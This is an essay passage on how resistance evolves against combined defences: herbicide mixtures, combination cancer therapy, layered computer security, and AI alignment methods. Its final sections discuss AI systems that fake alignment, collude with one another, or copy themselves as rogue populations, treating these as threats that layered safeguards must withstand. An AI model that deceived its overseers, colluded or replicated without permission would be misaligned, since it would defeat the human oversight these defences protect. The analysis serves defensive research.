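Weeds leave seeds in the soil that can sprout years later. This seed bank slows resistance at first, because susceptible plants keep emerging from seeds shed before the farmer began using a herbicide, much as susceptible insects arrive from a refuge. Once resistant plants have shed their own seeds, the seed bank preserves resistance and can bring it back years after treatment has changed, as HIV's latent reservoir can.

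A single waterhemp plant can produce up to 2.3 million seeds, according to *Integrated genomic and transcriptomic approaches reveal oxidative stress adaptation mechanisms*. If a field contains 10 million seeds and loses 60% of those remaining each year, about 256,000 are left after four years without new seeds. One missed plant that then sheds a million seeds would leave the field with nearly five times as many, and the new seeds would come from a plant that had survived everything the farmer used.

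Resistance also moves between fields. Waterhemp and Palmer amaranth have separate male and female plants, so pollen can combine resistances that arose in different places. The University of Arkansas Extension reports that live Palmer amaranth pollen has travelled up to 1,000 feet. Seeds travel much further, carried by water, manure, birds and farm machinery. In Argentina, one grower's contaminated machinery was largely responsible for spreading glyphosate-resistant Johnsongrass from north to south. Temple reports in *Managing Tough Weeds with Resistance to Multiple Herbicides* that Palmer amaranth was already resistant when it reached New York in 2019.

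In Illinois, careful management seemed worthwhile even if neighbours were careless, since being close to fields with resistant waterhemp was not an important predictor of resistance. Resistant seeds and pollen probably arrived, but effective mixtures would have stopped the resulting plants from multiplying. This protection would be weaker against metabolic resistance, because arriving weeds might survive every herbicide in the mixture.

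### Destroying the seeds

Waterhemp seeds survive for only seven to ten years in the soil, while those of some other weeds last more than 50, according to the University of Illinois. GROW, an American weed-management network, says that preventing waterhemp from setting seed for three to five years greatly reduces its numbers. Farmers can pull or hoe the survivors, grow cover crops that smother seedlings, and rotate crops to vary their methods of control.

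Another method, harvest weed seed control, targets seeds that are still on the weeds when the farmer harvests the crop. The combine collects these seeds with the grain and normally spreads them back over the field with the chaff. To prevent this, a mill on the combine can crush the seeds, or the farmer can leave the chaff in narrow rows and burn it. Researchers have investigated this burning in Missouri (University of Wisconsin Extension, 2017).

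Crushing and burning work whether or not a plant can break down herbicides. In the example above, weeds with metabolic resistance multiplied fivefold each year under the mixture. If the harvester collected 80% of their seeds and the mill destroyed 95% of those, 24% would remain, and R would fall from 5 to 1.2. A cover crop that stopped a third of the seedlings from emerging would then reduce R to 0.8, and the resistant population would shrink.

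Weeds could also adapt to having their seeds collected at harvest. Plants that drop their seeds before harvest, or carry them too low for the harvester to collect, would leave more offspring. But neither trait would protect the plants from the herbicides.

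## Cancer: why combinations of targeted drugs often fail

A tumour is a population of the patient's own cells that has escaped the normal limits on growth. Its cells mutate and compete much as microbes do, but they almost never spread to other people, so resistance has to evolve afresh in each patient. Doctors have cured some cancers with drug combinations since the 1960s, but combinations of newer drugs that target particular proteins have usually only delayed relapse.

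### Combinations that cure

Chemotherapy drugs kill dividing cells, mostly by damaging their DNA or disrupting cell division. When doctors gave these drugs singly to children with leukaemia, the disease went into remission for a few weeks or months and then returned. In 1952, the American researcher Lloyd Law argued that a second drug might kill the cells that resisted the first. In the early 1960s, Emil Frei and Emil Freireich, at the US National Cancer Institute, followed the model of tuberculosis treatment and gave children four drugs together. The drugs worked in different ways and had partly different side effects, so patients could tolerate useful doses of each.

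Doctors soon used the same approach against Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and in the 1970s they used it against testicular cancer. Treatments built on these combinations now cure about 90% of children with the most common childhood leukaemia, and most patients with the other two cancers. Palmer and Sorger note in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability* (2017) that single drugs cure few if any patients with the curable blood cancers, whereas combinations cure up to 80%.

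Palmer, Chidley and Sorger examined R-CHOP, a five-drug treatment for an aggressive lymphoma, in *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*. They attribute its success to low cross-resistance between the drugs and to their separate effects adding up.

### The number of resistant cells in a tumour

Targeted drugs block a particular protein that a cancer depends on. Vemurafenib, for example, blocks a mutant form of the protein BRAF that drives the growth of many melanomas. Tumours often shrink dramatically on such drugs and then grow back within months. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) used a mathematical model to explain why and to calculate how much a second drug would help.

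In the model, cells divide and die at random, at rates taken from melanoma patients. Before treatment, the tumours grew by about 1% a day. Melanoma cells divide about once a week, so about 14% of cells divided each day and 13% died. On vemurafenib, the median shrinkage across 68 tumours in 20 patients was 3% a day, which implies a death rate of 17% a day. The drug lowered R from 1.08 (0.14/0.13) to 0.82 (0.14/0.17).

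About 50 different mutations can make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug, and each occurs about once in a billion divisions. A single round of copying in a tumour of a billion cells would produce about 50 resistant cells. The model gives a much higher total. If no mutation protects against more than one drug, the expected number of cells resistant to all of k drugs is

X ≈ M·(nμ)ᵏ, where μ = (u/s)·ln(Ms).

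M is the number of cells in the tumour, n is the number of mutations that can defeat each drug, and u is the rate of each mutation. The chance that one cell's descendants survive in the long run is s, which equals 1 − 0.13/0.14, or about 7%. Dividing by s accounts for the extra divisions in a population where most new cells merely replace dead ones. The logarithm accounts for mutants that arose earlier and left descendants. In a tumour of a billion cells, about a cubic centimetre, these two corrections raise the number of resistant cells by a factor of about 14 × 18, from 50 to 12,700.

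| Cells in the tumour | Resistant to one given drug | Resistant to two given drugs | Resistant to three given drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12,700 | 0.16 | 0.000002 |
| 100 billion | 1.6 million | 25 | 0.0004 |

A single drug can nevertheless seem to have cured the patient. The researchers assumed that scans miss tumours of fewer than about 63 million cells. A billion-cell tumour shrinking by 3% a day falls below that size in about three months. Its 12,700 resistant cells, growing at 1% a day, do not become visible until more than two years after treatment starts.

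### The effect of one shared mutation

Patients with advanced cancer usually have several tumours, and a cure requires eliminating all of them. Bozic and colleagues counted the visible secondary tumours in 22 patients with pancreatic cancer, bowel cancer or melanoma and calculated the chance that treatment would fail. The table shows the patients with the fewest and the most cancer cells, and one from the middle of the range.

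| Patient's cancer cells | One drug | Two drugs, with one shared resistance mutation | Two drugs, with no shared resistance mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 100% | 68% | 0.1% |
| 54 billion | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| 260 billion | 100% | 100% | 28% |

The third column assumes that, among the 6.6 billion base pairs of DNA in a human cell, a single possible change protects against both drugs. With one such change, the chance of eliminating a tumour is approximately

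e^(−M·u·(1 + g/k)),

where g is the tumour's daily growth before treatment (0.01) and k is its daily shrinkage during treatment (0.03). The 1 in the brackets represents mutants that arise before treatment, and g/k represents those that arise while the tumour is shrinking. For a billion cells, M·u is 1 and the chance of success is e^(−1.33), or 26%. For ten billion cells, it is about 1 in 600,000. Adding a third drug does not help if the same mutation defeats all three.

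Mutations that confer resistance to both drugs may be hard to avoid. Bozic and colleagues point to genes for cellular pumps that expel many unrelated drugs, and to growth factors that can keep cells dividing when drugs block several signals. Even without such mutations, two drugs would fail in 37% of the 22 patients if their cancer cells divided daily instead of weekly.

Some cancers are easier to control because few of their cells can sustain the disease. If only 0.1% can, resistance is roughly a thousandth as likely to develop as if all of them could. That may be why a single targeted drug, imatinib, works so well against chronic myeloid leukaemia. In solid tumours, the share of cells that can sustain the disease is usually above 5%.

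### Together or one after the other

Doctors often start a second targeted drug only when the first has failed. For a tumour of a billion cells, the model predicts that giving two drugs together succeeds 99.9% of the time if no single mutation confers resistance to both, while giving them in sequence always fails. During treatment with the first drug, the cells that resist it grow back into a full-sized tumour. By then, thousands of those cells also resist the second drug, so the second drug fails when given alone. If one mutation can confer resistance to both drugs, the predicted success rate falls to 26% for simultaneous treatment and remains zero for sequential treatment.

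A small trial called BRCAAway made this comparison in men whose advanced prostate cancer had mutations in *BRCA1*, *BRCA2* or *ATM*, genes involved in DNA repair. The drugs were abiraterone, which blocks testosterone production, and olaparib, which interferes with another form of DNA repair. Urology Times (2026) reports that the cancer took longer to progress on both drugs together than on either alone or on the two in sequence. According to The ASCO Post's *Abiraterone Plus Olaparib Shows ‘Remarkable’ Survival*, median survival with the combination was more than five years. The result fits the model's prediction, although sequential treatment may also do worse because some patients become too ill to start the second drug.

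### When the second drug adds little protection

Many targeted combinations do not meet the redundancy condition, because a cell that resists one drug can still grow under the other. This can happen when both drugs act on the same chain of signals. For example, BRAF activates another protein, MEK, and doctors often treat melanoma by blocking both. A single change that restores the signal later in the chain lets a cell escape both drugs. In the trial data that Palmer and Sorger analysed, the median time before melanoma progressed was 9.3 months on the pair and 8.7 months on the BRAF drug alone.

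Side effects can also prevent patients from taking two drugs at full dose. *Berzosertib Plus Carboplatin Fails to Improve Responses in Pretreated mCRPC* (Kret, 2026) describes a trial in men with advanced prostate cancer. Carboplatin damages DNA and berzosertib blocks a protein that helps cells respond to the damage, so researchers expected the two drugs to strengthen each other. No patient's tumour responded, severe side effects became more common, and one patient died of sepsis caused by the treatment. The researchers ended the trial early. Lowering both doses may make such a combination tolerable, but each drug may then be too weak to control cells that resist the other.

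Drugs also penetrate tumours unevenly. Fu, Nowak and Bonhoeffer (2015), in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Drug Concentrations Can Facilitate the Emergence of Resistance*, modelled cancer cells that migrate between a well-treated site and a sanctuary. Susceptible cells could migrate first and then mutate under the drug, or mutate in the sanctuary and then migrate. When mutation and migration are both rare, the second route is faster if

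δ > s/(1 + s),

where δ is the fraction by which the drug slows the division of susceptible cells, and s is the fraction by which resistance slows division without the drug. If resistance costs 4%, the drug needs to slow division by only 3.8%, so the condition holds for almost any useful drug. Resistance found in a well-treated tumour may therefore have evolved elsewhere in the body.

In the model, a sanctuary no longer speeds up resistance if cells migrate often enough, probably because they keep leaving it for places where the drug can stop them. Blood cancers have less separation between sites, which may be one reason combinations have cured more of them. But childhood leukaemia has a sanctuary in the fluid around the brain, which most early drugs barely reached. Cures became common only after doctors began treating that area directly.

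### Unstable chromosomes and changes of cell state

The calculations of Bozic and colleagues include only small mutations at a fixed rate. Many tumours also have chromosome instability, meaning their cells often gain or lose whole chromosomes or large pieces of them when dividing. *Evolving Therapeutic Strategies to Exploit Chromosome Instability in Cancer* links this instability to greater variety among a tumour's cells and to drug resistance. A single gain or loss can alter hundreds of genes, including some that affect how cells respond to different drugs. Even if resistance to each of two drugs still arose separately, a tenfold rise in both rates would increase the expected number of cells resistant to both drugs in a billion-cell tumour from 0.16 to 16.

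Cells can also survive treatment by changing which genes are active, without any mutation. In 2010, Sreenath Sharma and colleagues exposed lung cancer cells to a targeted drug at more than 100 times the concentration that normally affects them. About 0.3% survived, and their descendants became susceptible again after growing without the drug. The survivors resemble bacterial persisters. In a billion-cell tumour, 0.3% would be 3 million cells, more than 200 times the number that Bozic and colleagues expect to carry a resistance mutation.

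Like dormancy in bacteria, a single altered state may protect a cancer cell from several drugs and give it time to acquire a resistance mutation. Some cells in this state eventually resume growing under the drug. The treatment itself may trigger the change, in which case a test before treatment would not find the resistant cells.

Some cancer cells change type. Certain lung cancers depend on a protein called EGFR, and drugs that block it work well at first. In a small share of patients, the tumour then turns into small-cell lung cancer, which grows without relying on EGFR, so adding a second EGFR drug would do nothing against those cells.

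### Why a combination can help without preventing resistance

Despite these problems, many combinations control cancer for longer than single drugs in trials. Palmer and Sorger showed that this can happen even if neither drug protects the other from resistance. Patients differ in which drug works for them, so a patient who takes two has two chances of receiving an effective one. Under "independent action", each patient does exactly as well on the combination as they would on whichever of the two drugs works better for them alone.

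The researchers tested this idea on data from a trial of two drugs that help the immune system attack melanoma. Tumours shrank substantially in 24% of patients on ipilimumab and 54% on nivolumab. If the responses are unrelated, 65% of patients (1 − 0.76 × 0.46) should respond to at least one drug, and about that many responded to the combination. The median time before the cancer progressed was 3 months on ipilimumab, 7 months on nivolumab and nearly 13 months on both. Independent action predicts 14 months if responses are unrelated and about 13 if they are weakly correlated.

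About two thirds of the combinations examined fitted independent action, including the BRAF and MEK drugs for melanoma. Bevacizumab with chemotherapy was one of the exceptions, controlling ovarian and bowel cancers for about two months longer than predicted. Bevacizumab makes a tumour's blood vessels more normal, which may make the chemotherapy more effective.

Researchers can test several drugs on the same patient's cancer by growing samples of the tumour in mice. Palmer and Sorger used results from 277 patients' tumours and found that the drug that worked best on average for a type of cancer was the best choice for only 49% of tumours. When they picked the best single drug for each tumour in hindsight, the results were as good as those of the best combinations.

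This benefit is different from preventing resistance. Suppose drugs A and B each work in 30 of 100 patients, and whether one works is unrelated to whether the other does. The combination then works in 51 patients, but in 42 of them only one drug is effective. These 42 patients are on hidden monotherapy, and their tumours should become resistant about as quickly as they would on that drug alone. Each drug could suppress cells resistant to the other only in the remaining 9 patients.

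Bozic and colleagues assumed that both drugs work against the original tumour, so their forecasts for two drugs apply only to patients like those 9. A trial's average results for all 100 patients would not separate the two benefits.

The distinction also affects whether patients need both drugs at once. Palmer and Sorger found that cetuximab extended survival in bowel cancer by about the same amount whether patients took it with their first chemotherapy or after chemotherapy had failed. If independent action explains most of a combination's benefit, a test that identified the right drug for each patient could achieve the same result with fewer side effects. But independent action cannot explain the cures in blood cancers, because a combination that works this way cannot cure a patient whom none of its drugs could cure alone.

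Later work has revised part of this account. *Lessons learned from 20 years of preclinical testing in pediatric cancers* reports that Palmer and colleagues attributed much of the success of recently approved combinations to additivity, meaning that each drug contributes its own effect. Additivity implies more benefit for individual patients than independent action does, but a combination with additive effects can still leave cells that resist both drugs.

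### Adaptive therapy

If no available treatment can eliminate a tumour, trying to kill as many cells as possible may shorten how long it can be controlled, because removing susceptible cells frees resistant ones from competition (competitive release). Adaptive therapy instead keeps some susceptible cells alive to compete with resistant ones for space and nutrients. Doctors treat until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, then pause. If resistance puts cells at a disadvantage when the drug is absent, susceptible cells grow back faster than resistant ones during the pause, so the drug should work again when treatment resumes.

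Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, use a model in which the growth rate of resistant cells is proportional to

1 − (R + αS)/K.

Here R and S are the numbers of resistant and susceptible cells (R is not the reproduction number), and K is the number of cells that the tumour's surroundings can support. The factor α measures how strongly a susceptible cell holds back resistant cells, compared with another resistant cell. If K is 10,000, α is 2 and there are 100 resistant cells, the resistant cells do not grow when 4,950 susceptible cells are present. If treatment reduces the susceptible cells to 1,000, the resistant cells grow at 79% of their maximum rate.

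Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive therapy at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida on 17 men whose prostate cancer had stopped responding to standard hormone treatment. They tracked each tumour by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The men stopped taking the drug abiraterone when their PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted when it returned to its original level. Their cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men who took abiraterone continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with continuous treatment. The men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of the time off the drug, and four were still repeating the cycle after 53 to 70 months.

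### Objections to the prostate trial

The trial was not randomized. The researchers drew the comparison group from hospital records of men who would have been eligible but had chosen standard treatment. With so few patients, differences in health or care could account for some of the gap. The two groups also differed in when a patient counted as progressing. A man whose scans worsened during a break could restart abiraterone and, if he responded, stay in the trial, whereas men on continuous treatment had no breaks. This could have lengthened the time to progression under adaptive therapy, though it would not explain the longer survival.

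In 2021, Hitesh Mistry published three concerns about how the researchers had analysed and reported earlier results. The researchers replied in *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021).

Earlier trials also compared intermittent with continuous hormone treatment for prostate cancer, and *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports little or no difference in outcomes. Zhang and colleagues blame the design of those trials. In one trial, patients had eight months of treatment before their first break, and only those whose PSA had fallen to a low level could take a break. By then, few susceptible cells would have remained to compete with resistant ones.

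The evidence for a fitness cost is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues infer that susceptible cells grow better without abiraterone because they outnumber resistant cells before treatment. But in the model of Bozic and colleagues, resistance has no cost and resistant cells are still rare, because resistance mutations are rare. Even without a cost, susceptible cells can slow the growth of resistant cells by crowding them, but resistant cells would not then become rarer during breaks in treatment.

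Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026) write in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* that adaptive therapy works only if treatment does not push susceptible cells into a drug-tolerant state, or if those cells quickly become susceptible again during breaks. It also requires a reliable way to track the tumour, and few cancers have a blood marker as convenient as PSA. Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* that a larger surviving tumour may produce more mutations, spread to new sites or cause severe symptoms.

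### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some newer evidence supports the idea of a fitness cost. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that resistant cells grew less well without the drug, carboplatin. Mice with ovarian cancer lived longer when researchers adjusted the dose to the tumour's response, although the average daily dose was no higher. A trial of the same approach in women, ACTOv, was due to finish recruiting on 30 November 2026, according to Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy*.

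Lung cancer may be less suitable for adaptive therapy. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2026 study in mice, identifies two obstacles, the cancer's capacity to evolve and the way tumour growth depends on crowding.

Wu and colleagues cite IMPROVE, a bowel cancer trial published in 2025 in which breaks from treatment extended survival and reduced side effects, particularly when the cancer was on the left side of the bowel. This supports intermittent treatment, but IMPROVE did not test the PSA-style rule of restarting when a tumour returns to its original size. Wu and colleagues also describe two ongoing melanoma trials that use fragments of tumour DNA in the blood to time the breaks. These blood tests could show whether resistant cells decline when treatment stops.

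Other researchers are trying to predict which patients would benefit from adaptive therapy. Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer*, calculated a score from PSA measurements during the first treatment cycle. Among 40 men whose cancer still responded to hormone treatment, those with higher scores had a much lower risk of progression. In 13 men with more advanced disease, the score correlated strongly with the time to progression. But all 53 men had received intermittent or adaptive treatment, so the study cannot show whether those with high scores would have done worse on continuous treatment.

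ANZadapt, a larger trial, addresses the main weakness of the Florida study by randomly assigning men to adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. Its planned enrolment is 168, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *ANZadapt*. ANZUP, the Australian and New Zealand group running the trial, lists it as in follow-up in its own *ANZadapt*, with no results yet.

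## Layered computer security: defences against opponents who plan

The computer security counterpart of combination treatment is called defence in depth. Organisations protect a network with several layers, such as passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and monitoring for unusual activity, so an intruder who gets past one layer still has to get past the others. If the layers fail independently, the chances of getting past each one multiply, as they do for resistance to several drugs. But microbes, insects and weeds vary blindly, whereas a person or a capable AI system can work out which layer stopped an attempt and change only that part of the next one.

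Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well layers hold against attackers who learn and attackers who do not.

### Attackers who do not learn

Suppose a system has n layers, and each fails to stop a given attempt with probability p. A single attempt gets through all of them with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

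L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

If five layers each fail independently 1% of the time, the probability that all five fail at once, pⁿ, is 10⁻¹⁰, so an attacker needs ten billion attempts on average. A sixth layer raises this to a trillion.

Even weak layers can work if there are enough of them. If an attacker makes five attempts against ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 1 in 1,000. Against five million attempts, 27 such layers keep that chance at least as low.

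This calculation assumes that the attempts differ. Lohn notes that today's large automated attacks mostly repeat one technique, so a defence that stops one attempt usually stops them all, much as a drug kills every cell of a susceptible clone. Attackers could use AI to vary the technique from one attempt to the next.

### Attackers who learn

Now suppose the attacker can work on each layer separately and keep what was learned. A layer stops an average of (1 − p)/p attempts before one gets past it, and from then on the attacker can pass it every time. Getting through all n layers takes about

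N = n(1 − p)/p

failed attempts. For five layers that each fail 1% of the time, this is 5 × 0.99/0.01 = 495, compared with ten billion for an attacker who does not learn. A sixth layer adds 99 attempts instead of multiplying the total by 100. In Lohn's extreme case, one failure teaches the attacker how to beat a layer, and five layers fall in ten attempts.

Layered security works like a combination lock. Five dials with 100 positions each have ten billion settings, and a thief who learns nothing until all five are right has to search through them. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the thief can set the dials one at a time in at most 500 tries.

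When each drug in a combination can kill the pathogen on its own, the others still kill a mutant that resists one of them. This redundancy keeps resistance from evolving one step at a time in a patient. An attacker stopped by the third layer of a computer's defences, however, survives and still knows how to pass the first two. If attackers can tell which layer stopped them, they can learn to beat the layers one at a time. Defenders can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer stopped an attempt.

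### Detection and repair

Lohn's answer to the learning attacker is that every attempt risks detection. Defenders who notice an attacker can remove the intruder, check their records to see which layers failed, and repair them. The attacker then has to start again. If defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d, Lohn's formula for the chance that one attacker beats every layer unnoticed is

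(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p).

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, and p and d are both 5%. Each layer stops 19 attempts on average, so 15 layers stop 285. The chance that all 285 go unnoticed is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 4.4%, which agrees with Lohn's figure of less than 5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula makes the layers look stronger than they are because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. In practice, some succeed sooner, and they are the most likely to escape detection. Suppose half the attackers passed a layer without any failures and the other half failed 38 times first. The average would still be 19 failures, and the formula would give a 38% chance of passing the layer unnoticed. The true chance would be the average of 100% and 14%, which is 57%.

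If the number of attempts varies at random, the chance of beating one layer before being noticed is

p/(p + d − pd).

This is 51% when p and d are both 5%. The chance of beating all 15 layers is then about 1 in 22,000, so an average of four or five of the 100,000 attackers would succeed. The table compares the two calculations for Lohn's example and for three stronger defences.

| Defences against 100,000 attackers | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach, attempts varying at random |
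|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, p and d both 5% | 4.4% | 99% |
| 15 layers, d raised to 10% | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |
| 15 layers, p reduced to 2.5% | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| 30 layers, p and d both 5% | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

With p and d at 5%, bringing the risk below 5% takes 22 layers, not 15. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because each added layer roughly halves the risk. A tenfold increase in the number of attackers requires only three or four more layers.

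When p and d are small, the chance of beating a layer unnoticed is close to p/(p + d), so it depends on how likely a break is relative to detection. If detection is ten times as likely as a break, the attacker has a 1 in 11 chance at each layer and about a 1 in 160,000 chance of beating five. If detection is impossible, perhaps because the attacker can study a copy of the defences in private, the layers only delay the attacker. Detection and repair thus end a partial success before the next step, as keeping R below 1 does in a patient.

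Speed matters in a similar way. In another of Lohn's models, an attacker's chance of passing n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time needed to beat a layer. If AI speeds up both sides equally, this chance stays the same, although attackers can make more attempts each month. If only the attackers become twice as fast, defenders need twice as many layers to keep the chance the same. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions.

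Lohn assumes that attackers do not share what they learn and that defenders repair every broken layer. If attackers who were caught passed on their discoveries, others could start partway through, much as bacteria gain resistance genes from their neighbours. On the other hand, a repair made after catching one attacker also shuts out others who had found the same weakness, an advantage for defenders that the model leaves out. All these calculations also assume that the layers fail independently.

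### How a shared weakness changes the product

Suppose that five layers each fail in 1% of cases. If they fail independently, all five fail together in one case in ten billion. Now suppose they all rely on a component that fails in one case in 1,000 and disables every layer when it does, much as cross-resistance can defeat several drugs at once. The other failures remain independent, and each layer still fails in 1% of cases overall, so testing the layers one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But all five now fail together in about one case in 1,000, ten million times as often. Adding a sixth layer that relies on the same component would barely help.

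Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the chance that two checks both fail as

(chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails) + covariance.

The covariance measures how much more often two layers fail together than they would if they failed independently. For any two of the five layers above, the product of their failure probabilities is 0.0001 and the covariance is about 0.001, so the shared component accounts for most of their joint failures.

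A shared weakness is more dangerous when the opponent can plan. In accidents, it matters only in the one case in 1,000 where it arises. An attacker who discovers the weakness can try to recreate that case and keep exploiting it until someone fixes it.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers have tried to make software failures independent through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program. The versions run in parallel, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

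They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs.

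However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, about 126 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Some students made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated but affected the same unusual inputs. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

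Supporters of N-version programming, led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, blamed the result on casual programming and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a later NASA study had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs developed using methods close to those the critics recommended.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 0.07% of inputs for single programs to 0.004% for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, roughly a fortieth of the observed rate.

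### Correlated errors in AI models

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, but the errors in these versions overlap too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI systems that write software, using 23 models from several developers and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases.

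The other 21 programs often failed together. On 429 inputs, two or more of them failed, compared with about 115 inputs expected if they failed independently. Of the 210 pairs among these programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, including 87 pairs in which the two programs were written by different agents. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

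Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that two shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar overlap across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 24% if all five came from the same model. Changing the model's instructions made little difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, which is worrying for security because attackers look for unusual inputs.

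Both studies used weaker models than the best now available. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Ghanem cites a 2025 study by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, which found that models' errors grew more alike as the models became more capable. If developers use related models to write, defend and test software, the models that defend and test it may overlook the kinds of flaw that the model writing it tends to produce. Researchers have not yet measured this effect across all three roles.

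Checks of a different kind can restore some independence. Ghanem recommends mathematical proofs and tools that apply fixed rules, because they do not learn from the same data as AI models, but they can check only the properties that someone has specified. Human reviewers can also help, but they are more independent if they decide before seeing the AI's answer.

Even with these precautions, developers cannot confirm by testing that layers fail independently when the claimed risk is extremely low. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, makes this argument about separately written programs. Showing with 95% confidence that all layers fail together less than once in ten billion cases would take about 30 billion trials without a joint failure.

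### Would AI alignment methods fail together?

AI developers also use defence in depth, for example by combining safety training with filters on user inputs and model outputs. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that every current technique is flawed but that layering them could give much stronger protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in building layered safeguards but says that attempts to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

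Filters can block harmful requests and answers, while alignment methods aim to make the AI system itself behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether these methods would fail under the same conditions. They point out that if ten methods each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail together could range from one in ten billion if the failures are independent to one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

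They considered seven methods. Three train a system using feedback from people, another AI system, or a less capable supervisor ("weak-to-strong" training). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering directly changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

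The table is based on Dung and Mai's summary of which conditions could defeat each method. It leaves out three combinations that they considered unclear.

| Condition | Methods at risk |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
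| Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Training on a narrow harmful task causes widespread bad behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
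| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

The three feedback methods are relatively easy to add to current training, but they share five of the seven conditions. Using all three may therefore provide much less protection than three independent layers would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the first is the only condition they clearly share. However, researchers have not yet shown that debate works as part of training a leading general-purpose system.

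These results are judgements based on existing research, not measurements of how often methods fail together. Two methods at risk from the same condition might not both fail when it arises. Some entries are also uncertain. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification in their table as not at risk from deception or collusion, but write in their discussion that systems trained this way may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and other controls applied after training, which might fail under different conditions.

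A system that pretends to be aligned poses a further problem because it is an opponent that can plan. Methods that rarely fail together by accident might still all fail if such a system could look for a situation that defeats them.

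## Rogue AI: would layered defences slow self-replicating systems?

An opponent that can plan would be even harder to stop if it could also copy itself. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. A rogue AI population would be a group of such systems that keeps itself running without anyone's permission.

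*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts an AI system as a member of a population only if it is active and can help to add more members. A stolen file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is not a member until a computer runs it. The population grows only if additions exceed losses, and copies are lost when they run out of computing time, lose access to machines or are detected. The reproduction number, R, therefore applies to AI systems as it does to microbes.

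### Self-copying in tests

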